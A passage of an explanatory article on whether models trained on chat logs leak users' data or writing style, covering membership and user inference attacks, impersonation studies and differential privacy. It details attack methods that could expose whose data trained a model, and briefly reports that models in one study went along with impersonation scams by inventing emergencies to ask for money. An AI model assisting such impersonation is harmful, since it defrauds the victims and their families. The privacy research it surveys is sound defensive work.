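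The paper's alternative is to slide a short window along the text and count how many windows have a lower loss under the fine-tuned model than under the reference model, so a single extreme token can't dominate the result. Over eleven datasets, this raised the AUROC from 75.4% for the best older attack to 83.9%, and the share of training texts caught at a 1% false positive rate from 5.2% to 14.6%. The attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) uses only tokens that the model predicts wrongly, and checks whether fine-tuning raised or lowered their probability. It caught 14.0% at a 0.1% false positive rate, against 1.8% for earlier work.

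The table applies the base-rate calculation to these results.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | False positives | Caught | Positive result is right if half were in the data | … if 1 in 100 was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues, Reddit | Other writing by the person | 1% | 1.5% | 60% | 1% |
| Kandpal and colleagues, Enron | Other writing by the person | 1% | 4.4% | 81% | 4% |
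| Banaei and colleagues, with the twin | The exact text | 1% | 3.8% | 79% | 4% |
| *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks* | The exact text | 1% | 14.6% | 94% | 13% |
| Ilić and colleagues | The exact text | 0.1% | 14.0% | 99% | 59% |

The datasets and models differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But an attacker with the exact text of a fine-tuning example can now sometimes reach a reliable conclusion about whether it was used, even when few of the candidates were in the data. User inference could probably use the same improvements, since the window method doesn't require the exact training text. However, fresh writing gives a weaker signal, and better statistics won't help distinguish Ana from people who write like her.

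### What is missing for chat logs

Nobody seems to have published a test of user inference on real chatbot logs, or on a model trained with the user turns masked. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) reviews earlier work on the problem and mentions only two studies of text-generating models, one by Song and Shmatikov on auditing such models and one on data from particular users in fine-tuning. According to Kandpal and colleagues, Song and Shmatikov's attack assumed that the attacker had the person's actual training texts.

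Masking users' messages during training should matter a great deal. Kandpal and colleagues' models were trained to predict what their users wrote, whereas a typical chatbot is trained to predict only the replies. An attacker could instead test how well the model predicts replies that the chatbot gave Ana in other conversations. But a chatbot with no memory of her would answer a given prompt the same way whoever typed it, so KL and χ² are both zero once the prompt is fixed. A model that fitted its data perfectly would then give no signal about her, however large her share of the data.

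Any signal would have to come from a model that fits imperfectly, or from replies shaped by something outside the prompt. If Ana asked forty questions about one obscure boiler, the model might predict answers about that boiler unusually well, which would leak her topic but not her style. If the chatbot used stored memories or standing instructions to answer her, its replies might differ from those it gave other people, and the model could learn the difference.

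Ratings are another possible route. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) studies membership inference on preference data, where each example is a prompt with a reply. It argues mathematically that direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on preferences without a separate reward model, tends to overfit them more than the older proximal policy optimization. A company that used its customers' thumbs up and down this way might therefore leave more evidence of whose ratings it used. However, the argument covers single examples, not all of one person's ratings.

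Most of these attacks need the probability that the model gives to each token of a text the attacker supplies. Anyone can compute this for a model they have downloaded, but Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, point out that commercial services typically return only generated text. They instead give the model the beginning of a text, sample the next word up to 100 times, and measure how close the samples are in meaning to the real next word. They repeat this for every word, with and without unrelated text in front. The attack's AUROC averaged between 69% and 73% on two public benchmarks. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, also estimate the probabilities by repeated sampling.

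Part of that score may be an artifact of how one of the benchmarks, WikiMIA, was built. It separates texts inside and outside the training data by date, and Puerto and colleagues explain that a program that only counts words can often tell old texts from new ones.

*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) tests a setup closer to a chatbot that trains only on its replies. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's service on about 15,000 instructions and answers, then gave it the same instructions and compared its answers with the originals. The comparison revealed traces of some training examples without using the model's probabilities. To use this method against Ana, an attacker would need both her prompts and the replies she received.

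## Whether a model can write or reason like a particular user

User inference gives only a yes-or-no answer. Someone who has only the model may also want to imitate a particular user, such as Ana, by producing new text that readers or software attribute to her. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) describes two criminal cases, those of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, in which the perpetrators sent text messages in their victims' style to mislead investigators. The perpetrators had to write these messages themselves, but a language model could impersonate anyone whose style it can reproduce.

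A model could pick up a user's style from a few samples pasted into its prompt, or someone could build a model or a written profile from that user's messages alone. A company could also train a single model on millions of people's chats, and a third party could then get it to write like one of them. Only this last route would be a leak, because someone who already has a user's messages can use them with a model that never trained on that user's chats. Nearly all the research concerns people who have the messages, but it still shows how good an imitation gets when the imitator has much better material than a general model is likely to offer.

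### Who has to be fooled

An imitation may convince one judge but not another. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages, 72,652 in all, to build five imitations of him on a small open model. One was fine-tuned on his messages, two looked up old messages or stored memories without fine-tuning, and two combined both methods. Judges saw the volunteer's real answer to a question mixed in with the five imitations' answers, and ranked all six by how likely they were to be his.

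Five strangers who knew only his basic profile preferred one of the imitations without fine-tuning to his real answers. Seven people who had been his friends for at least three years picked the real answers most often and found the imitations without fine-tuning least like him. The strangers were presumably judging whether an answer sounded human, so their preference is weak evidence that the imitation sounded like him.

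Friends aren't reliable judges either. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, ran a game for groups of three people who knew each other well. One player chatted for up to ten minutes with the other two, who both claimed to be the same person, and then had to say which one was telling the truth. Players were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is statistically no better than guessing.

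*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) reviews studies in which stylometric software could still distinguish a model's imitations of an author from the author's real work, though newer models' imitations seem harder to distinguish. An imitation may matter in court even if software can detect it. US federal courts expect expert methods to have known error rates, and Mikros points out that a defense lawyer can now suggest that a model wrote or altered a disputed text.

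### A few samples in the prompt

The easiest way to make a model write like a particular person is to prompt it in a chat window. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five texts by an ordinary writer and a summary of a sixth, then asked them to write the sixth in that writer's style. Software trained on the writers' real texts then listed the five most likely authors of each imitation. The table shows how often the list included the imitated writer when the model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators.

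| Type of text | Candidates | Summary only | Summary and five samples | The writer's real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Emails | 150 | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Reddit posts | 100 | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| Blog posts | 100 | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |

The high news score is very weak evidence that the model can imitate a journalist's style. The software named the right journalist 87.7% of the time even when the model had seen none of that journalist's writing, so the software was mostly recognizing the subject. Giving the model writing samples added only 4.5 points. The samples helped most with emails, where the score doubled. Reddit and blog posts are the closest of the four genres to chat, and there the imitations scored far below the writers' real posts. Authorship verification software accepted about 96% of Gemini's emails as the writer's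 own, but only 66% of its Reddit posts and 21% of its blog posts.

Increasing the number of writing samples from two to ten barely changed the scores, and choosing samples on the same subject as the new text made the imitations less recognizable. Wang and colleagues suspect that a narrow set of samples shows less of a person's range. They used only English text and no human judges. Their samples were also always the same type of text as the imitation, so the experiment doesn't show whether Ana's emails would help a model imitate her chat messages.

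Gupta and Ishihara repeated the exercise with newer models. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers whose style was unusually consistent, gave each model three of a reviewer's reviews (about 2,100 words), and asked for a review of a different kind of product. They then used an embedding trained to recognize authors to measure the distance between the imitation and the samples. An imitation succeeded if this distance was below the threshold that best separates pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

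Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched a sentence in the samples. When the researchers compared one half of each reviewer's own reviews with the other half, they found 58 such matches. Telling Gemini not to copy reduced its count only to 690. Copying would not help a third party who had no samples of the person's writing, unless the model had memorized the person's sentences.

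Reviewers with a more consistent style were easier to imitate. For five of the six models, the correlation between consistency and success was between 0.38 and 0.66. Having a distinctive style made no reliable difference. The correlation with consistency may come partly from the method, since the researchers measured consistency and success with the same embedding, but it makes sense that someone who always writes the same way is easier to imitate. Ana, who types "wat" to a chatbot and "Dear Mr. Okafor" to her landlord, would be hard to imitate. All six models date from January 2026 or before, and current ones may do better.

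Models also imitate a user's wording more easily than the user's behavior. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), models simulated chatbot users. Supplying real messages from the user made the wording closer to the user's for 11 of 12 models. But the simulated users' reactions during the conversation, scored separately, moved closer to the real ones for only three of the ten models with complete results.

### A model or profile of one person

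Fine-tuning a model on one person's messages works better than prompting for imitating that person. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) built imitations of 12 people from their private message histories. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to write each person's next message given the conversation so far. A second system summarized the history into memories and looked up the relevant ones during a chat. The study compared these imitations with larger commercial models that got a snippet of the person's messages in the prompt, plus the same memories.

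The judges were 114 people who already knew the person at least slightly. Each chatted for three minutes and then said whether they had been talking to that person or to an AI.

| Who the judge was talking to | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| The real person | 70.5% |
| Llama, full history, with memories | 44.4% |
| Llama, full history, no memories | 42.1% |
| Llama, 4,000 training examples, with memories | 35.1% |
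| Llama, 500 training examples, with memories | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memories | 25.0% |
| o1, prompted, with memories | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memories | 5.4% |

The real people convinced their acquaintances only 70.5% of the time, so the best imitation, at 44.4%, was closer to the ceiling than it first appears. The memories probably helped a little, but the two-point difference is well within the margin of error. The memories made the model more convincing on questions about the person's life but slightly less convincing in general chat, because it sometimes forced remembered details into the conversation.

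In *IMPersona*, a small model needed only 500 training examples to equal the best prompted model, and the computing cost less than five dollars. Few chatbot users will have that many messages in the logs. The WildChat conversations that researchers have used for training average about two user messages each, so 500 messages would take roughly 240 conversations. The messages in *IMPersona* were also written to friends and family, and people may write differently to a chatbot.

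The judges were mostly computer science students in their early twenties, and each imitation had to fool them for only three minutes. Judges who asked about something current, such as the recent Super Bowl halftime show or where the person was at that moment, consistently caught the models, and better imitation of style wouldn't prevent that.

Wellyanto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a richer description of one person, the lead author, instead of fine-tuning a model. He supplied an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test, notes on his own style and a 2,400-word autobiography. At each turn, software retrieved 50 passages from the archive and added them to the prompt with the other material. In rounds against a friend imitating him, players took the AI for the author 7 times out of 10. In rounds against the author himself, they correctly picked him 13 times out of 20. Neither result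 differs statistically from guessing, and the study had only one target.

The comments his friends made afterwards are more informative than the scores. They said the AI had his style but overdid it, with too many emoji and "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. It also agreed too readily. One friend, who had called the player incompetent and got no reaction, said that the author "would've pushed back". This is about the closest any of these studies comes to evidence on reasoning style, but the model may not have reacted simply because its prompt told it to stay on topic.

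Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while looking up old messages helped most with questions about opinions. But a system can retrieve an opinion someone has already stated without knowing how they arrived at it.

Some tools try to write down how a person works. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that turns someone's chat logs, emails and documents into a "skill", a folder of instructions that an AI agent can load. One file covers how the person talks. Another covers their methods and rules of thumb, which for an engineer might include checking authentication and input validation before looking at smaller problems. By late May 2026 the project had about 18,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* doesn't claim that a skill behaves like the person, and it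 reports no test of whether it does. *CounterPersona* (2026) lists three similar tools, Immortal-Skill, Anyone-to-Skill and Nuwa-Skill, and warns that people could use such software on someone without their consent.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of profile on chatbot conversations in *When Agents Learn to Be You*, the closest of these studies to chat logs. Their benchmark, AntiSkillBench, has 50 simulated users with 50 conversations each. They turned each user's conversations into a skill in three ways, one adapted from COLLEAGUE.SKILL, and used GPT 5.4 to check which of the user's traits each skill preserved. When GPT 5.4 also wrote the skills, the skills kept 88–92% of the points about communication style, 69–76% of those about personality and only 2–19% of the demographic facts.

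The researchers then measured whether an agent with the skill used the person's characteristic expressions. They called the score VocabGain:

VocabGain = (r_skill − r_none) / (r_full − r_none),

where each r is the share of those expressions that appear in the agent's writing. The agent has the skill in the first case, no information about the user in the second, and the user's complete profile in the third. Suppose the shares are 45%, 10% and 50%. The score is then 35/40, or 87.5%, which is almost exactly what GPT 5.4 achieved for communication style with the best of the three methods. A high score means that the skill is nearly as good as the complete profile. It doesn't mean that the agent writes as a real person would, because there was no real person. The users were inventions of a language model that had instructions to show their character in both the topic and the phrasing of every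 question, and few people are so obliging.

One attempt to protect these users had software reword each message neutrally before it entered the log. With the simplest way of making a skill, this reduced VocabGain for communication style from 87.3% to 6.5%, but the share of personality points that the skill kept fell only from 75.7% to 70.0%. So the rewording hid most of the users' writing style but much less of their personality.

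### One model trained on everyone's chats

All of these methods need one person's messages, which a third party with only the model doesn't have.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) built the sort of model that a third party would need. Developers use simulated users to test chatbots, but a chatbot told to play a user is too tidy and cooperative to be realistic. The researchers therefore trained models on users' messages, which loss masking normally excludes from training. They had GPT-4o summarize in general terms what the user wanted in each of 343,951 WildChat conversations. The model then learned to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, or to end the conversation where the user had. They called the larger version UserLM-8b.

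UserLM-8b imitates users as a group very well. In a comparison of 2,000 opening messages, it scored 94.6% for diversity of wording, where a higher score means less repetition, while real users scored 94.0% and GPT-4o playing a user scored 74.4%. A commercial detector of AI writing put the average chance that a message was human-written at 80% for UserLM-8b, 90% for real users and 3% for GPT-4o.

None of this shows that the model can write like any one of them. A model could give every message a fresh mixture of habits, such as Ana's "wat" with Ben's "please". Its messages could then be as varied as those of real users without any of them resembling a particular person's. To detect imitation, a researcher would have to check whether several messages in a row could come from the same user, and whether that user was in the training data.

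Naous and colleagues did neither, because they wanted to test whether their model had learned how users in general write. For that purpose, they were right to put all of each user's conversations into either the training set or the test set, so that the model was tested only on users it had not been trained on. They leave more personal versions of the model, which they imagine would cover particular groups of users, to future work.

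There is evidence that a model picks up the style of a smaller group. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes pairs of user models, each trained on a different collection of chats. The two models in each pair had the same tasks and talked to the same chatbot. A classifier that had seen only real conversations could still tell, well above chance, which collection each model came from. This would be uncomfortable if the collection were the chats of a small clinic's patients, but it would still reveal the style of the group rather than of any one patient.

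*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can imitate individual users. It compares simulated conversations with the same user's original conversation, in WildChat and four other collections. But the simulator receives a representation of that user, so the experiment tests what the representation contains, not what a general model retains from training.

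No published study seems to have tested UserLM, or anything like it, for leaks of individual users' style. A researcher could do this fairly simply by training the model once with a thousand chosen users and once without them, holding back some of each user's conversations. Both models would then continue the held-back conversations in the user's voice, given only the opening. If author-recognition software traced the continuations to the right user more often for the model trained on that user, the difference would be a leak. UserLM suits this test because its training doesn't mask the users' words. If it showed no leak, that would be reassuring about ordinary chatbots, which mostly don't train on users' words.

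### Finding one person in the mixture

Even if a general model had kept Ana's style, a third party would have to get it out. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) explains the difficulty. A model trained on many speakers, without labels saying who is who, learns a mixture. In simplified form, the probability of the next message x after a context c is

p(x | c) = Σ p(z | c) · p(x | z, c),

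where z stands for a possible author in a particular state of mind, and the sum runs over all of them. The context matters because it makes some authors more probable than others. A few facts, such as "a 34-year-old woman in Leeds", leave a great many people in the running. A long life story can narrow the field to approximately one.

Without any context, a model that had perfectly memorized how every user writes would write like Ana about as often as her chats occur in the training data, perhaps once in ten million attempts. A reader couldn't tell which attempt was the one that sounded like her.

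This leads to a simple argument that the leak is worthless. To get Ana's style from the model, a third party needs a way to identify her to the model, and to judge the result, they need to know how she writes. Both seem to require samples of her writing, and anyone who has samples can instead paste them into a prompt or fine-tune a small model on them for a few dollars.

The argument is right about many cases, including anyone with a large public body of work. But it assumes that the imitator has to check whether the imitation sounds like the person. A scammer who writes to Ana's mother doesn't need to know whether a message sounds like Ana, because they can find out from the mother's reply. Shi and colleagues found that every model they tried eventually went along with such a scheme, for instance by inventing an emergency and asking for money. The argument also assumes that the imitator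 needs a sample of someone's writing to specify whom the model should imitate, but a name might be enough. Names do appear in the text that models learn to write, for instance when a chatbot corrects a signed letter.

How much is left of the argument depends on what the third party already has.

Suppose Ana has never posted any writing publicly, and the scammer knows only her name and her mother's email address. The scammer has no samples of her writing to give the model, so anything of her style that it produced would have come from her chats or from someone else's chats that quoted her. But the model is also least likely to produce her style in this case. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 almost never named a writer it reported not knowing. Recognizing a writer is a different task from imitating one, but a model can't do either if it has no link between the writer's name and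 style. A few letters signed by Ana among millions of conversations would be a very weak link.

Now suppose that the third party has one leaked email. They could put it in any model's prompt, which seems to support the argument, but the email could also help a model trained on Ana's texts identify her as the author. Suppose Ana wrote one in ten million of the training texts, and each token she writes is on average about 6% more probable from her than from other people. Before the email is taken into account, the odds that she is the author are one to ten million. Each token multiplies those odds by about 1.063 on average, so they become even after about 260 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Another 100 tokens would raise them to more than 400 to 1.

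A model that had stored every user's chats perfectly could therefore identify Ana from one longish email, then write with habits that the email didn't show, such as her double question marks or the geese she signs off with. A model without her chats could imitate her only from the email. The leak would be the difference between the two imitations, and it could be large.

Real models mix different people's styles together, and the calculation doesn't predict what they would do. Ana's emails may also be a poor guide to how she writes in chats if her style differs between the two. Kandpal and colleagues got a signal from one email about whether a small model had trained on the sender's emails. Nobody has tested whether one email also helps a model write like its sender, beyond what the email itself shows.

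The third case concerns reasoning. Mr. Okafor, Ana's landlord, is in a dispute with her and wants to rehearse against a model that bargains as she does. He has a folder of her letters, but the chatbot wrote them. Her own thinking is in the logs, where she tried out three demands, dropped two and asked what would happen if she stopped paying rent. The argument that samples suffice fails completely here, because even a hundred of these letters would not show him how she reaches a decision.

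He probably wouldn't get anything from the model, though. Ana's steps are in the user turns, which the developer has probably masked. The replies contain a faint trace of them. A reply that begins "Withholding rent is risky" shows that she asked about it, but the same reply would suit anyone who had asked. The letters would also reflect the chatbot's style more than hers.

He also couldn't check the result. Only someone who has watched Ana make decisions could tell whether the model was making them her way, and the near-chance scores in *InMind* suggest that automatic tests are a weak substitute. If a model did leak the way Ana bargains, current tests would probably miss it.

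## Differential privacy, and what it protects

Failed attacks can't show that a model has kept nothing of anyone's style, because a better attack might succeed. For more assurance, a developer can train the model with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much the model can depend on any one unit of data. The limit holds against every possible attack, so if the unit were everything Ana wrote, it would cover even the way she bargains, which no current test could detect.

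### The guarantee

Call the training method A, and take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks one unit. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the standard definition. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two such datasets and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the random choices made in training. S could be all the models that complete "toodles, and mind the" with "geese". ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4. So if training without Ana's chats would produce a geese-completing model one time in a million, training with them could do so at most about 7.4 times in a million. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions,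 which developers usually set far below one divided by the number of people in the data (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*).

Differential privacy sets a numerical limit on how much a model trained with a given record or user's data can differ from one trained without it. This comparison is close to the one that defines a leak.

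The same ε limits how much any test can reveal about whether Ana's chats were used. If ε is 2 for each user and a test wrongly flags 1% of people outside the data, it can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of the people in it. After a positive result, someone who thought there was a 1% chance that Ana's chats were used could become at most about 7% sure, and someone who started at 50% could reach at most about 88%.

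Nothing anyone later does to the model can weaken the guarantee, unless they use the training data again. Zheng and colleagues call this post-processing invariance. The guarantee holds against clever prompts and against the further fine-tuning that recovered extra email addresses in *Sleeping Secrets*.

### Clip, add noise, count the budget

Most private training uses DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. In ordinary training, the software takes a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each, which is a list of numbers showing how to change every parameter to reduce the loss. It averages the gradients and moves the parameters a little. DP-SGD changes this procedure as follows:

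1. The software picks a random batch of units. If the unit is a user, it averages the gradients from several of that person's texts to get one gradient per person.
2. It clips each unit's gradient. If the gradient's length is greater than a fixed limit C, the software shrinks it to length C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is a setting that the developer chooses.
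4. It divides by the number of units in the batch and updates the model.
5. It counts how much of the privacy budget the step has used.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and C and σ are both 1. Ana's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). Ben's is (0.6, 0), which is shorter than 1, so it stays the same. The total is (1.2, 0.8). If the noise is (−0.7, 0.4), the noisy total is (0.5, 1.2), and the software updates the model with half of that. Leaving Ana out would have moved the total by a distance of 1, about as far as the noise moved it, so the noisy total is weak evidence of whether her data was included.

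With two people, the noise also hides most of what the model should learn. With 1,000 people, the total can have a length of up to 1,000, while the noise on each number is no larger than before. Private training therefore needs large batches. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise training a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual. Noise harms large models more because every parameter gets its own, and Zheng and colleagues note that the total variance grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They reduce it by adding noise only in the few directions in which fine-tuning mostly moves the model.

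The simplest way to calculate the total ε is to add up the ε of every step, so a thousand steps at 0.002 each give a total of 2. Developers use tighter calculations, and usually work backwards from the ε they want to the amount of noise they need. ε also adds up across models. If a company trained five successive models on Ana's chats with an ε of 2 each, the total for someone with access to all five could be up to 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000.

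### One conversation or one person

Suppose Ana has had ten conversations, and the developer treats each one as a unit. The guarantee then compares a model trained on all ten with a model trained on nine. But the nine still contain "wat", the double question marks and the geese. To compare a model trained on all ten with one trained on none, we remove the conversations one at a time, and each removal allows another factor of e^ε. Under this rule, called group privacy, a guarantee of ε for one unit becomes kε for k units.

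| Unit, with ε of 2 | Factor if Ana had 1 conversation | 2 conversations | 10 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 7.4 | 55 | 485 million |
| Everything one user wrote | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

A factor of 485 million gives no protection in practice, because it would allow her chats to raise the probability of an outcome from one in 485 million to near certainty. The allowance δ also grows, by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). If δ was one in a million for one conversation, it is 76 for ten, and because no probability exceeds 1, the inequality then rules out nothing. Group privacy gives only an upper bound, and Chua and colleagues note that tighter bounds exist for DP-SGD.

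The choice of privacy unit matters much more for style than for a secret mentioned once. A conversation-level guarantee protects a card number that Ana typed in one chat. But her style appears in all her chats, so a developer could accurately report a conversation-level ε of 2 for a model that had learned to write like her.

VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy, has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. They also say that a guarantee for each user would be better where developers can tell which data belongs to whom. The developers split long documents into several sequences, so a sequence can cover less than a whole conversation.

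In Google's own test, VaultGemma completed none of about a million randomly chosen training texts. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, suspected that most of those texts occurred only once in the training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of 14,460 sequences that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public training collection, and it completed 7.6% exactly. Gemma 2 2B, trained with a similar recipe but without the noise, completed 10.9%, and Llama 3.2 1B completed 10.7%. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't check how often each sequence appeared in it. But the result fits the guarantee, which gets weaker with every repetition, and a person's habits also recur in their writing.

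### Tests against real attacks

Kandpal and colleagues tried several defenses against their user inference attack, including DP-SGD on the Enron emails with a single email as the unit of privacy.

| Training | Loss on new text | AUROC of the attack | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2.43 | 88.1% | 4.4% | 27.9% |
| ε of 32 | 2.67 | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
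| ε of 8 | 2.71 | 66.7% | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| ε of 2 | 2.77 | 64.7% | 8.8% | 11.8% |

The attack performed much worse overall, but at the strictest threshold it caught twice as many people as before. That is a difference of only three people among the 68 senders in the training data. The fall from 27.9% to 11.8% at the looser threshold is more reliable because it represents 11 people.

Most of the improvement came with an ε of 32, which allows even one email to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of about 79 trillion, so the formal guarantee can't explain it. The noise probably made the model less able to overfit to the senders, but it also made the model worse in general. Ordinary training reached a loss below 2.67 within a third of one pass over the data. Part of the protection may therefore come from the model having learned less of everything. Private training also took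 24 hours, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested cheaper defenses, mostly on news articles:

- **Capping each user's texts.** This worked best, because the attack barely detects people who contributed only a few texts. But a developer needs a great many users to be able to throw away most of what each one wrote.
- **Removing duplicates.** This helped on news, where many articles were exact copies, but it doesn't help people whose messages are all different but similar in style.
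- **Clipping without noise.** This had no effect. The artificial users who repeated a phrase had gradients about as long as everyone else's, so clipping shrank both alike.
- **Stopping early.** The attack reached 95% of its final AUROC after 5% of the training on news, and after 18% on Reddit, well before the model had finished improving.

Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, tested stronger attacks on exact training texts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 10,000 news articles and ran a membership inference attack on it. When they trained all the parameters without differential privacy, the attack's AUROC was 97.8%. With differential privacy, it fell to about 58%, and reducing ε further made little difference.

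They also planted the sentence "The secret code is hzdh0831" in a set of Wikipedia articles, repeating it until it made up 0.25% of the samples, or about 92 copies. They had the model generate 1,000 possible completions and checked how highly it ranked the true code, using a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true code).

Exposure is about 10 if the true code ranks first among 1,000, and 1 if it ranks 500th. Without protection, the fully fine-tuned models reached the maximum. Exposure fell sharply even with an ε of 50, although a per-sample guarantee that weak is meaningless for 92 copies. The drop is encouraging for repeated habits, because noise evidently suppresses some repeated text that the guarantee doesn't cover. But GPT-2 models are old and small, and a planted code is much easier to hide than a style.

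Du and colleagues suggest that existing attacks may be too weak against private models. An ε of 1 still allows an attacker choosing between two equally likely answers to be right up to 73% of the time. The formula for this limit is e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which also caps the attack's AUROC. An ε of 2 gives a limit of 88.1%, the same AUROC that Kandpal and colleagues' attack reached with no protection. Guaranteeing an ε of 2 for each sender would therefore not have ruled out their result, though in practice the noise would probably have protected senders far better than the guarantee requires.

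### Protecting everything a user wrote

Chua and colleagues compared two ways of making the user the unit of privacy. In the first, Group Privacy, the developer keeps at most k texts from each person, trains with each text as the unit, and adds enough noise to protect all k. In the second, User-wise DP-SGD, the developer averages each sampled person's gradients before clipping, so a prolific writer can have no more influence on a step than anyone else. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails, where the median sender had written 2 emails and the most prolific 5,049.

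They measured quality by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. With an ε of 8 for each sender, Group Privacy scored 28.5 and User-wise DP-SGD 28.3. With an ε of 1, they scored 33.5 and 33.4. The same training without noise scored about 19, so using either method affected quality much more than the choice between them.

They also considered a method by Asi and Liu that is optimal in theory and needs less noise if different users' gradients are close together. It would have helped only if the gradients were within about a tenth of the clipping limit of one another, but the real ones were about ten times further apart than that. Different users' texts evidently change a model's parameters in different directions, as we would expect if their subjects and styles differ.

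These results are from 2024, on a model with 125 million parameters. Newer research has mostly protected smaller units. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects individual prompts, as its title indicates. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which covers fine-tuning and preference training on doctor-patient dialogues, protects single examples by default. It leaves protection of a whole patient as an extension, which it says would require more noise or fewer training steps. One practical reason for this pattern, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), is that most established software libraries for private training support only example-level privacy. Even for single examples, *DP-SelFT* (Wu, 2026) describes the quality gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning as substantial.

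An exception is *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), which protects all of one person's preference labels together. If Ana had rated 200 replies, its guarantee would cover her taste as a whole. The usual way to protect ratings is to flip some of them at random. The paper shows that when this method is used to protect whole users, the error grows with the square root of the number of ratings each user gives. Protection for the ratings doesn't extend to the prompts.

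Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is a commercial product that protects whole users. Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) describes a Gboard model, trained on people's phones, that predicts the next word for people typing in Spanish. The guarantee covered everything on a device. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* puts its ε at 8.9, which allows one person's data to make a given training result about 7,300 times more likely. That is weak on paper, but it doesn't get weaker as someone types more. Gboard is a demanding case for style because it learns directly from people's own words, which most chatbots probably don't, but its models are much smaller than a chatbot's.

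No company seems to have announced that it trains a chatbot on its users' conversations with a differential privacy guarantee for each user. The closest example may be Sinha's talk (2026), *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, about fine-tuning Google's Gemma models on businesses' own data with differential privacy. *Urania* (2025) applies differential privacy to chatbot conversations, but to summarize how people use AI rather than to train a model. It protects each conversation separately and describes protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem.

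The big chatbot companies are arguably in the best position to train with differential privacy. Chua and colleagues could hide each person among about 18,000 senders, and a company with 100 million users could spread the same noise over far larger batches. It would have to pay for the extra computing and accept a worse model. Sinha and McKenna report that models trained privately from scratch today are about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Private fine-tuning should reduce usefulness less, because it starts from a capable model.

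### Training on synthetic text

A company could instead fine-tune a private model on the chats, have that model write artificial conversations, and train the public chatbot only on those. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested whether such text reveals what the private model trained on. They planted twelve copies of each test passage in collections of movie reviews and news articles, and fine-tuned Mistral 7B on each collection. The model then wrote a new collection of the same size. One attacker could query the model, while another saw only the text it had written.

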